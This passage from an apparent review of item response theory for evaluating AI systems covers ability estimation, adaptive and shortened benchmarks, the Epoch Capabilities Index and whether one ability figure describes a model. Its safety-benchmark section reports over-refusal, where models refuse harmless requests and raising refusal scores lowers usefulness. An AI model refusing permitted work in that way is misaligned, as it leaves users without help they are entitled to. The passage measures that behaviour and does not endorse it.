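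When averages fail to separate systems, the simplest remedy may be to ask harder questions. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek 3.1 scores 91.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and GPT-4.1 87.6%. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked the same models to write formal proofs for a computer to check. DeepSeek scored 49%, Gemini 94% and GPT-4.1 35%. Proof writing is a somewhat different skill, so better measurement does not explain all of the increase in the gaps. Still, reweighting the MATH 500 answers probably could not have revealed gaps this wide.

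### Why the number correct can be enough

There is also a mathematical argument for the average. The one-parameter model's chance of success can be rewritten as exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)), which makes the chance of failure 1 / (1 + exp(θ − b)). Multiplying these chances across a system's whole row gives

probability of the row = exp(rθ) × exp(−B) / D(θ)

Here r is the number of instances the system solved, B is the sum of their difficulties, and D(θ) is the product of 1 + exp(θ − b) over all the instances, solved or not.

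Which instances the system solved affects only B, and the factor that contains B does not contain θ, so that factor cancels when an analyst compares how well two abilities explain the row. The factor D(θ) is the same for every system that took the same instances. The number correct, r, is therefore the only thing in the row that carries information about ability. Statisticians call such a number a sufficient statistic.

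A test might have three instances with difficulties −1, 0 and 1. One system fails only the hardest, and another fails only the easiest. A system of ability 1 would produce the first pattern 32% of the time and a system of ability 0 would produce it 27% of the time, a ratio of 1.2. They would produce the second pattern only 4.4% and 3.6% of the time, but the ratio is again 1.2. In this model, the second system's failure on the easiest instance exactly cancels the extra credit many people would want to give it for solving the hardest.

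The result has two conditions. Every system must take the same instances, and all the instances must have the same discrimination.

### When two right answers beat three

In the two-parameter model, each solved instance contributes exp(a(θ − b)) instead of exp(θ − b), where a is its discrimination. The same multiplication then produces exp(Wθ) in place of exp(rθ), where W is the sum of the discriminations of the solved instances. Ability now depends on this weighted total. Here are two systems on four instances with discriminations 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5:

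| | Inst. 1 (a = 2) | Inst. 2 (a = 1) | Inst. 3 (a = 0.5) | Inst. 4 (a = 0.5) | Number correct | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| System Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |

X ranks higher even though Y solved more instances. If all four difficulties are 0, the estimated abilities are 0.38 for X and 0 for Y.

A system with an ability of 1 is 7.4 times as likely as one with an ability of −1 to solve instance 1, 2.7 times as likely to solve instance 2, and 1.6 times as likely to solve instance 3 or 4. Y's three successes together favour the higher ability by 7.4 to 1, but its failure on instance 1 favours the lower ability by the same ratio, so Y's row is no evidence either way. X's row favours the higher ability by 2.7 to 1, which is weak evidence. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.9, so four instances are too few to choose between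 X and Y.

Whether this weighting suits a user depends on what the instances are for. If they are samples of one skill and the user wants to predict how a system will do on similar questions, the weights make good use of the data. If they are four jobs the user needs done, Y does three of them and X does two.

Discrimination is also calculated from the response table rather than from a judgement of which skills matter, so a skill that does not follow the general trend gets little weight, no matter how much a user needs it.

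In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they fitted a single ability across six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The language model Amber-6.7B gets worse at TruthfulQA during training, yet its estimated ability rose. The statistical model had in effect given more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend. The researchers then fitted each benchmark separately.

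When all the instances are at the system's own level, the gain in precision from weighting them is the average of a² divided by the square of the average a. For the discriminations above, that is 1.375, so 1,000 questions with this mix, scored by weighted total, measure ability as precisely as 1,375 scored by counting. This assumes that the analyst knows the discriminations exactly, and errors in the estimated weights reduce the gain.

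When every system has a result on every question, the weights mostly reduce noise. If success depends on a single ability and every discrimination is positive, a more able system has a higher expected score, so with enough questions the plain average also ranks the systems correctly.

### Systems tested on different instances

When systems take the same questions, a question's difficulty doesn't change how a right answer affects the ability estimate, because the weighted total contains discriminations but no difficulties. Hofmann and colleagues write that a right answer to an easy question affects the estimate differently from a right answer to a hard one, which is incorrect in this case. Difficulty matters a great deal when systems take different questions.

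Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, gives an example with two systems. One has an ability of 2 and takes only instances of difficulty 1. The other has an ability of −0.5 and takes only instances of difficulty −1.5. Each system's ability is one unit above the difficulty of its instances, so with a discrimination of 1 both average 73%, although their abilities are 2.5 units apart.

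An item response model can correct for this only if other systems link the two sets of questions.

Kang simulated larger cases in four fields, from language benchmarks to security software, and compared each method's ranking with the true one by rank correlation:

| Simulated field | Share of table filled | Range of difficulties | Average | Two-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | 100% | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
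| Drug trials | 65% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.5 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

When no results were missing, the average score ranked the systems correctly, even though the simulated tasks' discriminations ranged from about 1.1 to 3.2. In the security simulation, the second-best product fell to fifth place because it had faced mostly sophisticated attacks.

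Further simulations varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulties. In the worst case, with 70% of the results missing and some systems tested mainly on easy instances, the average score's correlation with the true ranking fell to 0.24. When results were missing at random, that correlation never fell below 0.77. The two-parameter model's correlation stayed above 0.99 throughout.

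All of these data, including those for the language benchmarks, are simulated from the two-parameter model itself. The model's near-perfect record therefore shows how well it works when its assumptions are exactly true. The average fails whether or not those assumptions hold, because anyone can raise a score by taking easier questions. Evaluators can avoid the problem without any model by running every system on every question, if they have the resources, or by comparing systems only on the questions they share.

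### Do ability estimates rank real systems better?

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, ran one of the earlier large tests on real language systems, using 161 systems and 11,873 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They repeatedly drew two separate samples of questions, ranked the systems on each, and checked how well the two rankings agreed. Rankings by ability agreed better than rankings by accuracy at every sample size. The improvement, which the researchers describe as modest, was greatest for small samples.

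They also compared rankings on the development questions with rankings on a separate test set, and ranking by ability was again more consistent than ranking by accuracy. But they compared each method's ranking only with another ranking from the same method. A ranking can be consistent without being correct, as an alphabetical ranking of the systems would be.

*Lost in Benchmarks* checks model rankings against those of two "arenas", where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues started with 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and picked the 1,000 most informative about the models' abilities. They measured agreement with the arenas by Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

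Among the strong models, τ was 0.24 with all the questions and 0.90 with the selected 1,000. A random 1,000 did no better than the full set. The values fit a comparison of just seven models, or 21 pairs, so the large gain comes from putting seven more pairs in the arenas' order, 20 instead of 13. With weaker models included there were 45 pairs, and the selection raised the number in the arenas' order from 37 to 38.

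The selected questions also spread the strong models out more, raising the standard deviation of their scores from about 3 percentage points to 5.5. The 1,000 questions with the highest discrimination separated strong models from weak ones, but the strong models' scores on them were almost identical.

The method estimated four parameters for each question from only 12 responses, far below Livingston's minimums, and the study describes no test on models that weren't used to choose the questions. Arena votes are also an imperfect measure, since people may prefer an answer for its style. Even so, the votes did not influence which questions the method selected, so the agreement is some evidence that most of the 41,871 questions were too easy to rank the best models.

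### Adaptive testing

The measure of how informative a question is, called Fisher information, also makes it possible to choose questions separately for each system. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the system's chance of success. Information is highest when P is one half and falls towards zero when success or failure is nearly certain. For a system of ability 0, a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 has an information of 0.25. One with discrimination 2 but difficulty 3 has only 0.01, because the system will almost certainly fail it.

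An adaptive test proceeds as follows:

1. Fit an item response model to existing results, to get the difficulty and discrimination of every question.
2. Start with a rough estimate of the new system's ability, and ask the question with the most information at that ability.
3. Update the estimate from the answer and choose the next question in the same way.
4. Stop after a fixed number of questions, or once the standard error is small enough.

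Rodriguez and colleagues tried a version of this on SQuAD, choosing questions for a whole group of new systems at once. With few questions, their method recovered the full ranking better than random selection did. Picking the hardest questions was worse than picking at random.

Hofmann and colleagues made the test fully adaptive. They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training. To check the rankings, they measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill. They also measured how closely the scores followed the order of training, since a model should usually improve as it trains.

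| Scoring | Questions per benchmark | Distance between ranks (lower is better) | Correlation with training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all | 9.1 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 50, random | 15.2 | 0.62 |
| Ability | 50, random | 11.1 | 0.69 |
| Ability | 50, adaptive | 8.8 | 0.86 |
| Ability | 500, adaptive | 8.3 | 0.88 |

Fifty well-chosen questions did about as well as the full benchmark, which for MMLU has some 14,000. But an evaluator who already has every answer improves the ranking only slightly by switching from accuracy to ability.

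Hofmann and colleagues report a much bigger advantage in noise. On their measure of how much a score fluctuates during training, the noise was 23.8 for accuracy on the full benchmark and 6.5 for the 50 adaptive questions. This comparison is hard to trust, because the noise was only 10.2 for accuracy on 500 random questions, and a full benchmark should not be noisier than a sample from it. The measure divides a score's total movement by its net change, so a model that barely improves on a benchmark gets a very large value. A few such cases could dominate the average.

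The number of questions an adaptive test needs also varies. To be precise enough to separate neighbours on the leaderboard, a test of one model on one benchmark needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway.

The method works worst for new models stronger than all the models used to fit it. They soon reach questions that none of the older models solved, and the method has no data for ranking those questions by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with new results. Their six test models had 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, which is fairly small by current standards, so the study does not show how the method performs on frontier models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks.

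### Shortened benchmarks

Adaptive testing gives different systems different questions. A simpler alternative is to find one small fixed set that reproduces the full benchmark's average. The single average score is still the target, and the item response model only reduces the number of questions needed to estimate it.

However, these methods usually need instance results from many systems before they can choose the set. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier methods that used from a few language models to more than 5,000, while its own method uses six. It creates artificial respondents by taking majority votes among subsets of the six, and keeps those whose accuracy falls in a range not yet covered. It then fits an item response model with several abilities, groups questions with similar parameters and keeps one from each group. The votes add no information beyond the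 six models' real answers, but they give the fitting procedure a more even spread of accuracies.

Huang and colleagues tested the short versions on real models that weren't used to build them. Across more than 100 benchmarks, the short versions cost 20% to 40% as much to run on average. Their scores were typically within 0.2 to 2 percentage points of the full ones, and the rank correlation averaged about 0.98. One short version of MMLU keeps 446 of the 14,042 questions and has an average error of 1.7 points.

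A rank correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach when the models differ widely. An error of 1.7 points would matter little to a developer tracking a training run, but it would make the order of two models close to meaningless if they were half a point apart, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 are on MATH 500.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Adaptive and shortened tests still require someone to run them. Comparing systems from published scores alone is harder, because developers test new models on new benchmarks and seldom return to the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, but more than 80% of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. The gaps were not random, because weak old models tend to have been tested on easy old benchmarks. Kang's simulated averages failed under these conditions.

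Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one instance and its average score as the response:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the two-parameter curve with a model's capability C in place of ability, a benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α in place of discrimination. Two models that share no benchmarks can still get comparable figures, as long as other models link their benchmarks.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Overview* of the index counts 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives other models a 90% interval relative to those two. Its *Methodology* shows how to turn an index value back into scores. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes, so a model at 140 should score 39%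 on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

Some evidence suggests that the index captures more than a typical benchmark does. Ho and colleagues used it to predict a separate measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

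The index still hides specialisation. Claude models do better than their index values predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Several Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A company that wants a coding assistant could therefore choose badly by picking the model with the higher index value. The index also leaves out speed and price.

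Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model at 160, but less well elsewhere. However, the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, so the indices cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

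The index is also somewhat easier to manipulate than a plain average, because its values depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes and how it divides them. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any answers. They would prefer to use results on individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only averages. Question-level data would solve the splitting problem, but MMLU, with 14,042 questions, would then count about 70 times as much as GPQA Diamond, with 198, unless someone chose different weights.

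## Whether one ability figure describes a system

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI system one number, as do most of the item response models described so far. If one number determined success, each system would solve nearly everything that lower-scoring systems solve, and a user could buy the highest-scoring system they could afford for any job. But if abilities are separate, the system with the higher number may fail at the work the user needs done.

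How often a stronger system misses instances that a weaker one solves depends on the instances' discrimination. Suppose a weak system has an ability of 0, a strong one has an ability of 1, and a benchmark has equal numbers of instances at difficulties −2, 0 and 2. With a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, the strong system should miss about 18% of the instances that the weak one solves, even though one ability figure describes each system. With a discrimination of 3, it should miss about 2%. Such misses therefore count against a single ability only if there are more of them than chance would produce, or if they follow a pattern.

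### Three assumptions and their tests

Unidimensionality means that one number per system is enough to predict its results, apart from chance. The usual test is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why results on different instances or benchmarks rise and fall together. Analysts can also fit one model with a single ability and another with several, then check which better predicts results not used in the fitting.

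Monotonicity means that higher ability never lowers the chance of success on any instance. An analyst can test for it by checking whether the item characteristic curve drawn from the results ever falls, or by comparing instances in pairs. If one ability governs the test, success on any two questions should rise together, as Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) point out in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*.

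Local independence means that among systems of equal ability, success on one instance doesn't help predict success on another. To test it, an analyst subtracts the statistical model's predictions from the actual results and checks whether the remaining errors are correlated across instances. A second ability missing from the model also produces such correlations. If some systems are better at geometry than their general ability suggests, results on geometry questions will still be correlated after the analyst has accounted for general ability.

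### Evidence for one ability

Hardy and colleagues hypothesize that language models might be simpler to describe than people because all of them start by learning to predict internet text. This shared training may outweigh everything that developers do afterwards, in which case a model that is better at predicting text would be better at almost everything. The hypothesis allows for smaller differences from later training.

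Huang and colleagues' method for shortening benchmarks relies on unidimensionality in part of its theory, and they checked the assumption on MMLU-Pro, MMLU, Winogrande and HellaSwag. They estimated a difficulty for every question and plotted the success rates of 20 models on each benchmark against question difficulty. Every curve started high, dropped around some threshold and stayed low, and stronger models had higher thresholds. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models share one ordering of the questions.

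The curves are weaker evidence for a shared ordering than they seem, because each is a moving average over many questions. Suppose a benchmark is half mathematics and half language, and one model is good at the mathematics and another is equally good at the language. At medium difficulty, each would solve about half the questions, so their curves would look the same even though they had solved different questions. Huang and colleagues recognise that such a benchmark would break the assumption, but their plots could easily fail to show the problem. They also judged the curves by eye, and their difficulty estimates come from a model that gives each system five other numbers.

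Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report a better test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks, dropping four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they fitted the one-parameter model twice, once with a single shared ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used each version to predict the fifth of the results they had held back.

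For pairs of benchmarks with the same capability label, such as two reasoning tests, estimating separate abilities raised the AUROC by only 0.012 on average. The gain was 0.016 for two reasoning tests and 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test. On this evidence, a model's results on a knowledge test predict its results on a reasoning test about as well as its results on another reasoning test would.

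### Questions on which stronger models do worse

In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion, that no single ranking of models exists even within one benchmark. They used the results of 112 models on ten benchmarks. When they fitted the two-parameter model to 3,000 questions, they found many with discriminations near or below zero. They also compared pairs of models on two sets of maths problems, MathQA and GSM8K, and calculated the share of the weaker model's correct answers that the stronger one got wrong. This share would be close to zero if the models formed a strict ranking, but for many pairs it was well above that.

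The comparison of correct answers needs a different baseline, because a one-ability model with ordinary discriminations also predicts a share well above zero, as the 18% in the example above shows. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions like MathQA's raise the share further, since a weaker model's lucky guess doesn't make a stronger model more likely to solve the same question. The test would be more convincing if Yao and colleagues had compared the observed shares with those a fitted one-ability model predicts.

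Discrimination can also be near zero because the questions are too hard for the models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* groups 567 MMLU questions by the share of models that solved them. The average discrimination was −0.02 on the 144 questions that fewer than 20% of models solved, and 0.46 on those that 60% to 80% solved. MMLU questions have four options, so the models did worse than random guessing on the hardest group, and their few successes there were unrelated to their general strength.

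Yao and colleagues also compared the fitted model's predictions with the results. For 42.5% of the questions, it predicted that practically all the language models would succeed or that practically all would fail, but the results were unanimous for only 2.7%. If "predicted" means the more likely outcome, a flat curve would produce this mismatch, because a question that every language model has a 70% chance of solving gets a prediction of success for every language model. If it means probabilities close to 0 or 1, the fitting went wrong, because a proper maximum likelihood fit matches each question's overall success rate. The mismatch is not evidence of several abilities under either reading.

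Their negative discriminations are harder to dismiss. Fitting ten benchmarks together probably produced some of them, since the ten include TruthfulQA, on which Hofmann and colleagues saw a model get worse as it improved elsewhere. If so, the negative values reflect a second dimension that separates benchmarks rather than questions within a benchmark.

### Factors inside ordinary benchmarks

The researchers behind OpenEval, the archive of instance results, looked for dimensions within single benchmarks. In MMLU-Pro they interpreted four factors:

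- formal, quantitative problems with several steps
- recall of facts within a field, with simple reasoning
- understanding and explaining concepts
- judgement about applied cases

These factors cut across school subjects, so two physics questions could depend on different ones. To name the factors, the researchers gave GPT-5 the 100 questions most strongly tied to each and revised its suggestions by hand. They also checked the names against outside tests. They expected the quantitative factor to correlate with both GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and a set of olympiad maths problems, and the applied factor to correlate more with GPQA than with the olympiad problems. The results broadly matched these expectations.

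Finding four factors does not rule out one dominant ability. The researchers chose to interpret the top four and do not report how much better four factors predict than one. They also rotated the factors using varimax, a method that tends to divide a strong general factor among several. The factor names call for some caution too, because a similar analysis of MMLU produced five factors, four of which had exactly the same names as those in MMLU-Pro. The two benchmarks may depend on the same abilities, or GPT-5 may have reused the same phrases when naming the factors.

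Their clearest finding comes from a much simpler test. Task 15 of bAbI, a set of toy reasoning problems, gives facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. Every question needs the same deduction. The researchers grouped about 1,000 questions by their ties to the top three factors:

| | Answer "wolf" | Answer "cat" | Answer "mouse" | Answer "sheep" |
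|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 221 | 225 | 0 |
| Second group | 326 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The groups follow the answer word almost perfectly. Models apparently differ in which animal they tend to name, perhaps because a wolf is a natural thing to be afraid of. This breaks local independence, since a model that gets one "wolf" question right is more likely to get the next one right, whatever its skill at deduction. A model that always answered "wolf" would score about a third, and neither an average nor a single ability figure would show where that score came from.

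### Safety benchmarks

The strongest evidence for more than one dimension comes from tests of how models behave. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, collected results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks for *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, two explained 69% and three 77%.

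They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Their criteria for choosing the number of factors did not all agree, so they treat the finding of at least two factors as robust and the third as additional structure.

Four benchmarks fall under refusal strictness. Three of them give higher scores for refusing harmful requests. The fourth, OR-Bench-Hard, contains harmless requests that look harmful and gives higher scores for answering them. Abilities on OR-Bench-Hard correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with those on two of the others, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A model can raise its scores on those two by refusing more requests of every kind, but this lowers its score on OR-Bench-Hard.

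Because the negative correlation is so strong, one number for how readily a model refuses would describe all four benchmarks fairly well, provided the analyst reverses the scores on OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing them raises the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. But calling this number "safety" would be misleading, because past some point a higher value only means that the model is less useful.

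The same issue affects a result from Desai and colleagues. Separate abilities helped most when they paired a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal one, raising AUROC by 0.062. But a shared ability in their model must raise success on both benchmarks or neither, so it cannot represent a trade-off. Reversing one set of scores, as they did in another comparison for benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour, would show how much of the gain arises only because the two sets of scores run in opposite directions.

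Truthfulness is better evidence that a second number is needed. The truthfulness factor had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so a model's refusal rate is almost no help in predicting whether it repeats common falsehoods.

The third factor is doubtful. It rests on two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.58: AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests much as HarmBench does, and Health-ORSC, which concerns health. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers marked by simple text matching. The other two factors also correspond to the method of marking. Language models judged the answers on all four refusal benchmarks, while a classifier and a text-similarity model marked the two truthfulness benchmarks. The marking method cannot explain why OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction to the other refusal benchmarks, but it could explain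 why AdvBench does not group with them.

Desai and colleagues found that, among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer-and-marking format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-answer refusal tests. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. BBQ includes questions such as which of two people is strong when the passage does not contain the answer, and a model may answer wrongly because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

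### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 20 models on each of four benchmarks | Success curves, judged by eye | One ability |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 models, 48 benchmarks | Rank correlations and prediction of held-back results | One ability nearly enough for capabilities, less so for safety |
| Yao and colleagues | 112 models, ten benchmarks | Two-parameter fit and overlap of correct answers | No single ranking |
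| *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* | MMLU-Pro, MMLU and a bAbI task | Factor analysis of questions | Several factors |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 models, eight safety benchmarks | Factor analysis of abilities | At least two factors |

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the tested models vary in ability. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark is the sum of its general ability and a skill specific to that benchmark, and the specific skill has a standard deviation of 1. If general ability has a standard deviation of 3, as it might among models of every size, scores on two benchmarks would have a correlation of 9/10, or 0.9. If it has a standard deviation of 0.5, as it might among a few leading models, the correlation would be 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The same two benchmarks would seem to measure one ability in the first group and two in the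 second. The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, which favours finding a single ability, whereas buyers mostly choose among models that are much closer together.

The kind of benchmark matters at least as much. Developers want more of every capability, and larger models tend to improve at all of them together, but developers make different choices about how readily a model should refuse. That would explain why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found several factors even though their models also varied greatly in size.

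The methods can also mislead in different ways. Averaged success curves can hide specialisation, counting exceptions to a ladder can make chance variation look like specialisation, and factor analysis can detect effects too small to change predictions much. Most of these results would make sense if capability tests drew on one dominant ability and some smaller skills, while behaviour such as refusal varied separately.

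### Models with several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each system more than one ability. With two, the usual form is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the system's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the instance's discriminations for each, and a higher d makes the instance easier.

Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can compensate for weakness in the other. Take a maths problem written in French, with both discriminations equal to 1 and d equal to −2. A system with an ability of 1 in both maths and French has a 50% chance of solving it. So does a system with 3 in maths and −1 in French, though it can barely read the question. The measurement layouts described earlier avoid this compensation by multiplying two separate chances. With logistic(θ₁ − 1) × logistic(θ₂ − 1), the first system has a 25% chance and the second about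 10%. An analyst has to decide which form suits the task.

Yao and colleagues use a compensating model that also takes account of each question's text. A neural network turns the text into a vector whose direction represents the subject and whose length represents the difficulty. Each language model has a vector too, and its ability on a question is how far that vector extends in the question's direction. The chance of success is logistic(ability − difficulty).

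Suppose two questions have arrows of length 1 along different axes, and two language models have arrows (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). The first model has a 73% chance of answering the first question correctly and a 38% chance on the second. The second model has the reverse, so neither ranks above the other.

The method predicted results on new questions more accurately than all five alternatives that Yao and colleagues tried, the best of which was right 74.1% of the time. It needed as few as 16 numbers per language model to do this. None of the five alternatives was a one-ability model that also used the text of the questions, so the comparison does not show how much the extra abilities contributed.

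More abilities require more data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four abilities directly to 134 language models and 5,055 questions. The largest had about 25,000 parameters to estimate. They tested each version on language models left out of the fitting and reported a total log-likelihood. Converted to an average probability per answer (a geometric mean), the results are:

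| Abilities | Average probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% |
| 2 | 67.4% |
| 3 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 68.4% |

Using two abilities instead of one brings only a small improvement for a typical answer, but across so many answers the improvement is far too large to be chance. The improvement per answer may be much larger for an unusual model, such as one that refuses readily and repeats falsehoods. Two abilities did better than one on one standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

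Several abilities are also harder to interpret than one. The sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ is always equal to

((a₁ + a₂)/2)(θ₁ + θ₂) + ((a₁ − a₂)/2)(θ₁ − θ₂)

If θ₁ is maths and θ₂ is language, the second version describes the same system by its overall ability and how much stronger it is in maths than in language. Both versions predict every result equally well, so analysts cannot tell from the response table which pair of abilities is the real one. They choose a version that is easy to name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore describe their factor names as summaries, not as validated concepts. Demand profiles avoid this problem by fixing the meaning of each scale before any system takes the test, but someone has to choose the scales.

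### Generality

Generality, the second indicator that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed in 2018, is a simpler addition to a single ability figure. It is high when a system succeeds on easy instances and fails only on hard ones. It mirrors discrimination, because it measures how sharply one system's success falls as difficulty rises.

One way to calculate it uses the system characteristic curve, the plot of accuracy against difficulty. Let A be the area under that curve, and let M be the area under the curve of difficulty multiplied by accuracy. Then

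spread = √(2M − A²), and generality = 1 / spread

Here are two systems on instances whose difficulties run from 0 to 5, with equal numbers in each band:

| | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | Average | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System G | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| System H | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Systems G and H have the same average and the same area, 2.5, but a user could safely give G any task with a difficulty below 2, whereas H might fail at any difficulty. A system with a perfectly sharp cut-off would have a spread of zero and unlimited generality.

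If every system had high generality on the same difficulty scale, the systems would form a ladder, with each one solving everything that the systems below it solved. Low generality can mean that a system is erratic or that it is a specialist. Suppose a test had equal numbers of law and chemistry questions in each difficulty band. A system that solved every law question and no chemistry question would score 50% in every band and have a spread of 2.5. An erratic system could have the same figures, so telling the two apart requires results by subject.

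Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the indicator to programs that play Atari games and to entrants in a general video-game competition, treating each game as an instance. Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, the two Animal-AI agents described earlier, had similar success rates but differed in much the same way as G and H.

### Failures on easy instances

People who see a system solve a hard problem tend to trust it with easier ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested whether this trust was justified for the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families. The tasks included addition, anagrams, and geography and science questions, and the study measured difficulty by what people find hard.

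The models in the study did better on tasks that people find easier. But even the largest had no range of easy tasks on which they made no errors or on which people could reliably spot the errors. Older models often avoided answering, whereas newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. The most advanced model tested was GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date.

Results from somewhat newer models seem to fit a single ability better. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* covers 72 models released after June 2024, tested on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Of these questions, 373 were each solved by at least 80% of the models, but not by all. Their average discrimination, the correlation between solving a question and scoring well on the rest of the benchmark, was 0.50. For a question that 90% of models solve, this means that the models that failed it scored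 about 1.7 standard deviations lower on the rest than those that solved it. Most failures on easy questions therefore came from weak models, as we would expect if a single ability determined performance.

Stronger models still make mistakes. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model discussed earlier had abilities at least two levels above what a typical GSM8K problem demands, yet it got 9.5% of the GSM8K problems wrong, though some of the problems it missed may be faulty.

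The MMLU-Pro figures also use a different meaning of "easy" from the *Nature* study, based on whether most models solve the question. A question that any child could answer but most models get wrong would therefore count as hard, and a strong model's failure on it would not look odd.

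## How far difficulty depends on the systems and conditions tested

A question's difficulty depends on who sits the test. Educational testers can define a population, such as 14-year-olds in one country, and draw a sample from it, but there is no comparable population of AI systems. Evaluators test whatever systems they can afford or get access to, and a laboratory can easily add many variants of one system, like the 120 neural networks in the OpenML-CC18 studies. For this reason, Hernández-Orallo objects in the tutorial by Lalor and colleagues that item response models depend on the population tested.

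Some of this dependence is harmless. The harmful part arises when different systems find different things hard.

### The arbitrary scale

As explained earlier, an analyst can shift an item response scale, and usually stretch it, without changing any prediction. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, write out the transformation for the two-parameter model. In the notation used here, for any number m and any positive number s, it is

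new θ = (θ − m)/s, new b = (b − m)/s, new a = s × a

For example, a system of ability 1.5 has a 73% chance of succeeding on an instance with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1. With m = 3 and s = 2, the ability becomes −0.75, the difficulty −1.25 and the discrimination 2. The chance is still 73%, because a(θ − b) is still 1.

If an evaluator always sets the average ability to zero, adding ten very strong systems will lower every instance's difficulty, although the instances are the same. A difficulty of 0.5 in one study therefore can't be compared with 0.5 in another until someone aligns the scales using shared systems or instances. But shifting the scale never changes which of two instances is harder.

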